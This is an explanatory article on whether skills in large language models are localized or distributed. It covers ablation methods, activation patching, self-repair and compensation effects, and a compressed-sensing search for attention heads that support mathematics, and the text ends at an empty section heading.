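# Localized versus distributed capabilities in large language models

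## What it means for a skill to sit in one part of a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Training on enough text gives it many skills, such as adding numbers, writing computer code, conversing in Chinese and summarizing contracts. Developers don't choose where in the network these skills end up, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of trained networks, try to find out. A skill is localized if removing a small set of the model's parts badly damages that skill but leaves others nearly intact. It is distributed if it depends on many parts, most of which also serve other skills.

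If each skill sat in a few parts of a model, a developer could remove a dangerous one, and someone who wanted only a coding assistant could keep the coding parts and discard the rest. If skills share most of their parts, either change considerably reduces the model's general ability. Most of the evidence comes from models of 1 to 35 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders cannot run the same experiments on the strongest commercial models, so much less is known about those.

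### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that later work on localization has widely adopted. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final step converts this sum into a score for every possible next token.

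A layer has two stages. In the first, attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a value vector from the residual vector x at each position (v_i = W_V x_i), sums these vectors across positions using attention weights (r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j), and maps the result back into the residual stream (W_O r_i). If a sentence mentions Ada and later refers to her as "she", a head might carry information from the position of "Ada" to the position of "she". The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream.

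The second stage is the MLP block, or feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. In a mixture-of-experts model, many parallel feed-forward networks (the experts) replace the single MLP block, and a small network called the router sends each token to a few of them. All of these components are made up of weights, or parameters, which are the individual numbers that training adjusts.

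*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, describes a fairly typical model with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying these figures gives the following rough inventory.

| Part | Number in the model | Weights in each |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | 32 | about 176 million |
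| Attention head | 1,024 | about 1.3 million |
| Neuron | 458,752 | about 12,300 |
| Single weight | about 8 billion | 1 |

"A small set of components" can mean very different amounts of the model, depending on whether the components are neurons, heads or MLP blocks. A head is about a hundred times the size of a neuron, and an MLP block is more than a hundred times the size of a head. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, has about 16,000 heads and 6.7 million neurons.

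Every component adds its output to a shared sum, so a researcher can delete one attention head's contribution and the rest of the model will still run. But the deletion also changes the input to every later component, which makes the result harder to interpret. If removing a head ruins the model's arithmetic, that head may do the arithmetic itself, or it may only supply something that later components need to do it.

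### Skills, facts and benchmark tasks

A capability, or skill, is something a model can do across many inputs, including inputs that never appeared in its training text. A fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, is a single stored association, and locating facts in a model is a separate line of research. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "capability" only for behaviour that does not rely solely on factual knowledge or memorization. The distinction is not sharp, because speaking Chinese takes thousands of facts about Chinese words, and a model may well have memorized that seven times eight is fifty-six.

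A benchmark task is narrower than a skill in another way. GSM8K, for instance, is a fixed set of school word problems. Solving one takes arithmetic, but also reading the story and writing the answer in a form that the scoring program recognizes, and damage to any of these abilities lowers the score. Bair and colleagues guard against this by also testing on datasets they didn't search. They use 100 GSM8K problems to find the heads that mathematics depends on, then check the damage on a separate set of arithmetic questions. For code, they search with one collection of programming problems and check on a second. If performance drops on the second dataset too, the heads matter for more than the peculiarities of one test.

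### Four tests of a localization claim

Researchers test a set of components by ablating it, which means replacing its output with an uninformative value, often zero, and then measuring what the model can no longer do. The choice of value can change the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) sets out four properties to look for and applies them to circuits, which are small subgraphs of components and connections that researchers think are responsible for one behaviour.

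A set is necessary for a skill if removing it damages the skill more than removing a random set of the same size and kind. The comparison matters because a network with fewer working parts is likely to do worse at everything. Li and Subramani draw their control set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and compute

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

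Sufficiency reverses the experiment. The researcher disables the rest of the model and checks whether the set alone reproduces the skill.

Specificity means that removing the set damages this skill much more than other skills. Two ways of measuring it can give different impressions. Bair and colleagues remove the mathematics heads and then test the model on other skills, such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. Li and Subramani test a single task and compare the damage from removing its own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of other tasks. They call the difference the specificity gap.

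Consistency measures how much the individual examples of a task depend on the same components. If different addition problems depend on different groups of components, the model has no stable "addition part." Li and Subramani score every component on each of 1,000 examples of a task and list the top-scoring 10 percent for each example. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these lists. Consistency is the average share of each list that belongs to the circuit.

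Each property can hold without the others. Bair and colleagues found heads that were necessary but far from sufficient, since the model performed poorly when they kept those heads and disabled most of the rest. Conversely, if two heads do the same job, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, because one can still do the job when the other is disabled.

Li and Subramani's experiments on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters illustrate the other two properties. For whole heads and MLP blocks, consistency was high, and under one of their two scoring methods the task circuit covered a median 88.6 percent of each example's list. But specificity was nearly absent, because removing another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy about as much as removing its own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. For single neurons, removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more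 than removing another task's, but median coverage was only 3.9 percent. On Boolean logic problems, the same heads and MLP blocks recurred from example to example, but removing them did little more harm than removing the control set. Reporting only one of these properties therefore leaves the question of localization mostly open.

### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 on a mathematics test and 80 on a reading test. A researcher removes three sets of components, one at a time and restoring the model in between, and obtains these invented scores:

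| Removed | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Set A | 40 | 79 |
| Set B | 78 | 45 |
| Set C | 40 | 42 |

Removing set A halves the mathematics score and barely changes the reading score. If removing a random set of the same size leaves mathematics at 77, the necessity of A for mathematics is (77 − 40) / 80, or about 0.46. A may be the mathematics part of the model, but the scores fit just as well if mathematics is the more fragile skill. Both tests might draw on one general resource, with mathematics failing as soon as the resource runs a little short, while reading fails only after a much larger loss. Any modest damage would then produce the scores in the second row, and A would have no special connection with mathematics.

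The results of removing set B rule this out. If the fragility account were right, reading would fall to 45 only after a much larger loss of the general resource than removing set A caused, and mathematics should then be below 40, but it is at 78. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of results a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than either result alone because varying the amount of one kind of damage cannot produce both, so the two removals must have impaired the model in at least two different ways.

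The model still scores 40 without A, so the result does not show that all of its mathematical skill sits there. How much skill a score of 40 represents depends on the test, since guessing alone earns about 25 when there are four answer choices. The result also does not show that A could do mathematics by itself. A researcher who searches a thousand heads for the set whose removal most lowers the mathematics score will find some set that lowers it on the questions used in the search, even if only by chance. Li and Subramani therefore measure the damage on 200 questions not used in the search.

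Removing set C damages both skills. The natural explanation is that both depend on something C does, such as keeping track of word order. Bair and colleagues report heads like this in real models. They call them universal heads, and removing them severely harms many tasks at once. Two other explanations need checking first. C may simply be large, in which case removing a random set of the same size would do similar harm. Or C may contain some components that serve only mathematics and others that serve only reading, in which case removing smaller parts of C would damage one skill without the other.

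Neurologists first mapped the language areas of the human brain by observing how speech broke down after local injuries, and two recent papers use the same method on language models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tests models damaged in different places for aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, using a battery of tests. Damage to the feed-forward networks led to vague content, short or formulaic strings and drift away from the prompt, while damage to attention produced a different pattern of symptoms. This is a dissociation between two kinds of component, but it does not show that two skills, such as mathematics and reading, each have their own small set of parts.

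### Why single neurons can mislead

Even a clean experiment can mislead if it tests the wrong unit, and there is good reason to think that the neuron is often the wrong unit. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space, the space of all values the neurons can jointly take, that stands for one concept. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions, but the features then interfere somewhat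 with one another. This interference is low when features are sparse, because two features that would interfere are seldom active on the same input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. It describes superposition as likely to occur in real models too, but expresses much less confidence that the exact geometry will carry over. Removing one neuron may therefore slightly damage several unrelated skills, and a skill that occupies a single direction may look distributed when measured by the number of neurons involved.

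To recover those directions, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. Its encoder expands an activation vector x into a much longer vector f, and its decoder approximately rebuilds x from f. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the entries in f, so only a few entries are nonzero on any input. Each entry, or feature, corresponds to one direction in the original space, which researchers inspect by looking at the texts that activate it. They can ablate a feature by subtracting its direction from the model's activations, as they would ablate a head or a neuron. The features depend on the length of f and the strength of the penalty on its entries, so a skill may appear to involve a few features in one sparse autoencoder and many in another.

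### Separate regions or shared parts

On one general view, different skills use separate parts of a trained model, and a careful search should turn up sets like A and B for most pairs of skills. Bair and colleagues take this view of the models they tested, which range from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and call localization "a general organizational principle" of transformers. On the other view, a skill is the joint product of many parts that also serve other skills, and most searches should end with something like C. Li and Subramani's results for heads and MLP blocks favor this view. The two views are partly compatible, since a skill can depend on a few parts of its own and also on many shared ones. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same models, discrete circuits could be isolated for functions such as grammatical fluency, yet the different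 patterns of language loss were heavily entangled.

Some researchers expected separate regions because of results from simulated evolution. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon evolved small networks toward goals that kept changing but always recombined the same subproblems. The networks became modular, with dense clusters of connections and few links between them, whereas networks evolved toward a fixed goal did not. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, got modules from a fixed goal by penalizing connections. The task was to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input both contained an object. After 25,000 generations, networks evolved with the penalty scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, against 0.18 for networks selected for performance alone. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56 percent of runs with the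 penalty and in none without it. Some writers on AI safety infer that training will produce modules in language models too, because the training text also contains endless problems that recombine the same subproblems.

The inference is loose. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that changing goals produce modules only at certain rates of change and only in some types of network. Penalizing connections has also produced modules outside simulated evolution. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), networks that learned by trial and error split into modules as the researchers raised the penalty, though performance collapsed when they raised it far enough. Ordinary training of a language model does not penalize the number or length of connections. In a transformer, the residual stream also links every component to all the later ones,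 so the wiring diagram has none of the clusters that Clune and colleagues could count. Researchers therefore have to look for modules mainly by removing parts and seeing which skills fail.

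## How removing a component is done, and how the method changes the result

Removing a component from a transformer means replacing its output with something else, and the replacement becomes part of the input to later layers through the residual stream. Even omitting an attention head entirely replaces its output with zero. Researchers have tried several replacements, which can produce very different results for the same components in the same model.

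### What stands in for the missing output

A(x) denotes a component's normal output on an input x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the main ways of replacing this output in an ablation.

| Method | What replaces A(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | the average of A(x′) over a dataset | How much depends on the way the output varies between inputs? |
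| Resampling | A(x′) for a randomly drawn input x′ | How does the model do with a realistic output that has nothing to do with x? |
| Noise | A(x) + random noise | How much does blurring the output hurt? |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one relevant detail changed | How much depends on that detail? |
| Optimal | the constant a* that does the least damage | How well could the model do with no information from the component? |

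Zeroing a component comes closest to physically removing it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that a developer can delete a zeroed component outright, whereas a component fixed at its mean becomes a constant vector that the model still has to add. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains the drawback of zeroing, which is that zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average one. For example, if a neuron's value stays between 9 and 11 on all text, only the variation within that range can carry information about the input, but zeroing the neuron also removes a constant of about 10 that the later layers adjusted to during training.

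Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies between those inputs. The result therefore depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3 percent of such sentences. It uses the repetition to rule out the repeated name. An average over these sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three random names.

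A similar problem can arise with a broad skill. If a researcher averages a head's output over arithmetic problems only, the average may still carry a signal that the text is arithmetic, and a head that only supplies this signal will look useless.

Resampling replaces a component's output with the output it produces on some other text. The replacement is realistic, but it brings in information about the wrong input. If a head normally passes on the name "Mary" and the replacement passes on "Susan", the model loses the right name and gains a wrong one. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the damage from false or contradictory information "spoofing". A measure of a component's importance should count only deletion.

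Their own method, optimal ablation, is meant to keep spoofing as small as possible. It fixes the component's output at

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction on an input X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a, L measures how far the two predictions differ, and E is the average over the inputs of the task. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. No other method that withholds all information about x can do less damage. Resampling, for instance, draws a different value each time, and its average damage is an average over constants that are each at least as harmful as a*. Whatever damage it does beyond that of a* must be spoofing.

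The drawback is that a* is specific to one task. A constant tuned on arithmetic problems can supply whatever all arithmetic problems have in common, so a small loss under optimal ablation means only that the component's *variation* within the task matters little.

Noise and counterfactual inputs differ from the other methods because they leave some information about x in place. Using a counterfactual input also requires a suitable one to exist. One is easy to write for the sentence about Mary and John, because only the names have to change. It is much harder to define a neutral counterpart for a working computer program or a paragraph of Chinese.

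### Patching between a clean and a corrupted input

Counterfactual ablation is one of two forms of a more general technique called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean input, which it answers correctly, and a corrupted input, which it doesn't, and stores the output of every component in both runs. In a third run, on one of the same two inputs, the researcher replaces one component's output with the output stored from the other input, lets everything after it recompute, and records how much the answer changes.

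Patching a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching a clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that component alone is enough to restore the answer. A search in one direction can miss components that a search in the other would find. Heads that duplicate each other may show up only when the researcher restores them. If a task needs two heads together, corrupting either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one has no effect.

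The way a researcher corrupts the input also affects the result. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". An earlier method adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times the natural one. They compared this with replacing the vectors with an optimal constant. On clean prompts, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6 percent. Noise lowered this to 12.3 percent and the constant lowered it to 8.7 percent, so the noisy vectors may still have contained some information about the subject.

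They then restored the clean attention outputs at the last token, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 percent, while windows centred on the middle layers, 15 to 23, recovered an average of 1.7 percent. With noise, the best window recovered 20.2 percent and the middle layers 7.0 percent. The same model on the same prompts therefore looks much more localized when the corruption uses the constant than when it uses noise.

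Wang and colleagues introduced a finer version, path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes. For example, they could change a head's direct contribution to the final scores while every other head still received that head's normal output. Unlike ordinary ablation, this distinguishes heads that contribute to the answer directly from heads that contribute only through other heads.

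### How much the choice of method matters

Li and Janson used six methods to remove each attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small in turn on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zeroing, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. If their reasoning about spoofing is right, about nine tenths of the damage that zeroing typically did on this task did not come from losing the information in the component.

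The ablation method also changed how components ranked by importance. The study used counterfactual ablation as the reference, since it is easy to do well on this task, and compared the other methods' rankings with it. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resampling ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation. A researcher who picks the top few components by zero ablation may well pick different ones than the reference method would.

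The choice of ablation method affects both how small a circuit can be and how well it appears to perform. García-Carrasco and colleagues wrote a program that goes through GPT-2 Small from the last layer to the first and permanently removes every component whose ablation changes the predictions by less than a set threshold. They tested it on tasks including completing three-letter acronyms, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". When they ablated components by setting their outputs to zero, they could shrink the model by at most 20 percent before accuracy collapsed on this task. When they used mean outputs instead, they could shrink it by 33 percent, keeping all 12 MLP blocks but only 2 of the 144 attention heads, and the model still got every test item right.

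Attention heads hold a third of the counted weights, so a 20 percent reduction leaves at least 58 heads in the model. The task thus appears to need two heads under one method and dozens under the other. Removing MLP blocks as well left 3 heads and 6 blocks, a reduction of 66 percent, with an accuracy of 83.6 percent.

The two heads are part of an 8-head circuit that other researchers had found by hand. On average, the extracted models contained only a fifth of that circuit's heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contribute little, and that others can be approximated by their average output. Heads of the second kind still do something in the full model, but on a narrow task their output barely varies, so a constant can replace it.

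How good a hand-built circuit looks also depends on the ablation method. Li and Janson evaluated the circuit of Wang and colleagues by ablating everything outside it, and searched for better circuits no larger than that one. Under mean, resampling and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with 84 to 85 percent less error than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, it found circuits with only 29 percent less error.

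These examples all come from narrow tasks in a small model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) looked at general prediction in larger models. They removed random sets of attention neurons, the individual numbers that heads compute before the final map back into the residual stream, and used the same sets for each method. One method, peak ablation, sets a neuron to its most common value. Mistral 7B, a model of 7 billion parameters, normally predicts the next token correctly 60.1 percent of the time. With half of its attention neurons removed, its accuracy fell to 51.3 percent with peak ablation, 49.7 with the mean, 48.0 with zero, and to between 17.9 and 27.0 with three kinds of resampling. Zero and the mean gave similar results because most of these neurons have values centred near zero.

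This ranking does not hold for every model. In RoBERTa Large, a model trained to fill in missing words, zero did the least damage of the three constants once 90 percent of the neurons were removed, and the peak value did the most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* that fixing a unit in an image-recognition network at its mean harmed performance more than setting it to zero, the opposite of the acronym result. A likely reason is that these units could not go below zero and may have been at zero for most images, which would make zero a more typical value than the mean. The least harmful constant seems to be the one closest to the component's usual value, which has to be checked for each model.

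What a unit responds to does not reliably show how much removing it will harm the network. Morcos and colleagues also measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of images, and compared this with the harm done by removing it. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.43 in a larger one for photographs.

### Compensation by other components

The rest of the model can also make the result of removing a component misleading, because later components change what they do when an earlier one is missing.

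Wang and colleagues came across this while checking their circuit, which has 26 heads. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name into the prediction. They measured performance by the score, or logit, of "Mary" minus that of "John", which averaged 3.56. When they ablated all three name movers at once, this difference fell by only 5 percent.

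Path patching in the damaged model showed that other heads were now writing the name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these behave much like weaker name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two mostly copy the wrong name, John.

Backup heads make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. The circuit of 26 heads reached 87 percent of the full model's score with all other heads ablated, but a circuit can pass that test and still leave out heads that the model would use if others were removed. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the circuit and the full model after removing the same heads from each. If the circuit includes every relevant head, the removal should affect both equally. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But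 a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two scores up to 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's original score of 3.56. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that nobody had identified.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla that DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated each of the 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers in turn, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

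For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt the later layers that use the output.

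Two kinds of change partly compensated for the ablated layer. The first was that other attention layers contributed more to the answer. In one example, attention layer 20 did so after layer 18 was ablated. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The second change was in late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer. They lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

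Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the same happens on ordinary text and for single heads. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model of 1 billion parameters, on a million tokens of its own training data and resampled one head at a time. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several models, the largest of them with 7 billion parameters. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so that the model did better without the head.

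Part of the explanation is surprisingly mundane. Before it computes the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, and dividing by the smaller number S′ enlarges everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, so rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. Zeroing makes the problem worse. In one head they examined, zeroing shortened the stream on all the tokens where the head mattered most, while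 resampling shortened it on 91 percent of them.

Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron, reacting to that head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

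A more speculative idea is that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers correct whatever error remains in it. If an early head has not yet copied the name, a later head with the same ability would do so. In experiments, backup heads started copying names when they received the residual stream that normally goes to the name movers, which supports this idea. But the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the preceding token.

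Compensation can make a localized function look dispensable. Three heads do most of the name copying in intact GPT-2 Small, but removing them to test whether they are necessary would cause hardly any loss. Compensation can also change which components appear most important. If a head contributes 2.0 to a score and the rest of the model makes up for 70 percent of its removal, the measured loss is 0.6, so a head that contributes only 0.8 but has no backup appears more important.

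Whether this counts as an error depends on the researcher's goal. The direct effect matters for explaining how the model normally works, but a developer trying to delete a dangerous skill should care about what the model can still do afterwards. If backups restore the skill, then for that purpose it was never confined to the original three heads. With the eight backups it would still involve only 11 of 144 heads, but a search that removes heads one at a time would have trouble finding them.

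Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair ruins the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be misjudged. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the final rescaling fixed, or using path patching.

### Compensation as a dose effect

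Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reply that most of this only looks like repair. They argue that the components that seem to step in were already opposing the removed one in the intact model, and that their opposition simply falls when it is removed. Anti-erasure works the same way. They add that the opposition is proportional to the signal it opposes, and that ordinary ablations have hidden this because they change the signal by an uncontrolled amount.

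They worked with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert, and asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer "True" or "False". In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that support the correct verdict. Let a(x) be a core neuron's value on one statement and a(x′) its value on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2, and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to a dose of

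λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. At 0, the value is the same for both statements, and at −1 it is the value the neuron normally has for the opposite statement.

Suppose the neuron has the value 4 on the given statement and 0 on its partner. Then m = 2 and Δ = −4, and zeroing the neuron gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−4) = −1. This is a full inversion, because zeroing has replaced the evidence that the statement is true with evidence that it is false. Now suppose the two values are 10 and 8, so that m = 9 and Δ = −2. Zeroing gives λ = 2(9 − 0)/(−2) = −9, far outside the neuron's natural range of −1 to +1 on this pair. The same operation on the same neuron lowers the dose from +1 by 2 in the first case and by 10 in the second, a disturbance five times as large.

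Other methods have the same problem. With equal numbers of true and false statements, mean ablation gives an average dose of 0, but single pairs reached doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from the same set is about equally likely to draw a statement of the same kind, which gives a dose near +1 and changes nothing, or one of the opposite kind, which gives a dose near −1. These differences in dose might explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text.

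They then varied the dose deliberately and measured how much each of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. Within the natural range, they describe the contribution E of a direction r by an affine law, a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is what the direction contributes when the core has no signal, and γ_r is its fixed response to the core. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. In the intact model (λ = +1), its contribution is therefore about −1.06, which counts against the correct verdict. The contribution shrinks to −0.33 at λ = 0 and becomes +0.40, in favor of the verdict, at λ = −1. An experimenter who compared only λ = +1 and λ = −1 would mistakenly conclude that the neuron had switched on as a backup. A true backup's contribution would stay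 flat as λ decreased, then jump when the core failed.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, so they opposed the core, and the other 16 passed its signal on. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at two doses left out of the fit, depending on the model. Smooth curves predicted the same points better, so the responses are gradual and roughly linear, but the evidence does not favor a straight line over other smooth shapes.

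Replacing the core's activations with those from the opposite statement lowered the model's total effect, its combined preference for the right answer on both statements, by 53 to 57 percent. This is a large drop for one or two neurons. The replacement removes the original signal and also inserts the opposite one, so replacing every activation in the model would completely reverse the preference, a drop of 200 percent. The core therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the largest possible change.

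Ahmad and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 Small and the Mary-and-John task, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven opposed the core. Five of the seven were backup heads from the original study. Their slopes were small, however, between −0.02 and −0.13, compared with −0.89 for a head already known to suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response to the core. These results fit the idea that the model mostly loses an opposing force when the name movers are removed, but the researchers accept that some heads may really switch on.

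They also disagree with Rushing and Nanda about rescaling. They found that it explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. This figure is hard to compare with Rushing and Nanda's, because swapping one natural value for another doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

The main evidence comes from one task, in which a True or False verdict is read from a single token, and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress truth-related words. The law fails outside the natural range, where the responses level off. Measuring a dose also requires a partner input that pulls the component the opposite way. True statements have such a partner, but skills such as translation or programming have no obvious opposite. Ahmad and colleagues also leave open whether their account extends to tasks in which a model writes more than one word.

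## Attention heads that a single skill depends on

The name movers of GPT-2 Small serve one narrow task in a small model. Bair and colleagues looked for the heads that much broader skills depend on, such as mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing, in six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. For mathematics, zeroing five heads cut every model's score by at least half and hardly changed its results on general tests. This is probably the best evidence so far for strong localization.

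### Searching a thousand heads with a hundred tests

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. The obvious way to find the ones a skill depends on is to remove each head in turn, test the model, leave out the head whose removal hurt performance most, and repeat. Finding five heads this way takes 5,120 tests. Bair and colleagues need as few as 100 because they remove heads in random groups and then work out which heads caused the drops in performance. The technique comes from compressed sensing, a signal-processing method for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

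The search rests on two assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. Additivity means that removing several heads costs about as much as the sum of removing each one alone. If y_i is the model's score in test i, and Φ_ij is 1 when head j is off in that test and 0 otherwise, then

y_i = β₀ + Σ_j Φ_ij x_j + ε_i.

Here β₀ is the intact score, x_j is the change that removing head j causes, and ε_i covers everything else, including interactions between heads. With 100 tests and 1,024 unknowns, countless solutions fit the scores. Bair and colleagues pick one with a sparse regression called the Lasso, which minimizes

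(1/2M) Σ_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j Φ_ij x_j)² + λ Σ_j |x_j|,

where M is the number of tests. The second term penalizes every nonzero x_j, so most of them end up at exactly zero. The heads with the most negative values are the candidates.

For example, a hypothetical model might have six heads and score 80 with all of them on. Each test switches off three heads, and each head is off in a different pair of tests.

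| Test | Heads off | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 70 | 10 |

The score didn't drop in test 2, so heads 1, 4 and 5 don't matter, assuming that removing a head never raises the score. Among the other heads, removing 2 and 3 together lowers the score by 40 points, removing 2 and 6 lowers it by 30, and removing 3 and 6 lowers it by 10. The only solution is a drop of 30 points for head 2, 10 for head 3 and none for head 6. This takes four tests instead of six, and the saving is much larger with a thousand heads.

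Suppose instead that heads 5 and 6 back each other up, so that the score drops by 30 points only when both are off. The score doesn't change in tests 1 to 3, which suggests that none of the six heads matters, but it drops by 30 points in test 4. Separate effects for each head can't explain these results unless removing some heads improves the score. The search can therefore miss heads that compensate for one another.

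To search for mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues ran tests that each switched off 20 heads, about 2 percent of the total. They balanced the groups so that every head was switched off about equally often, which was only about twice in 100 tests.

### What the removals cost

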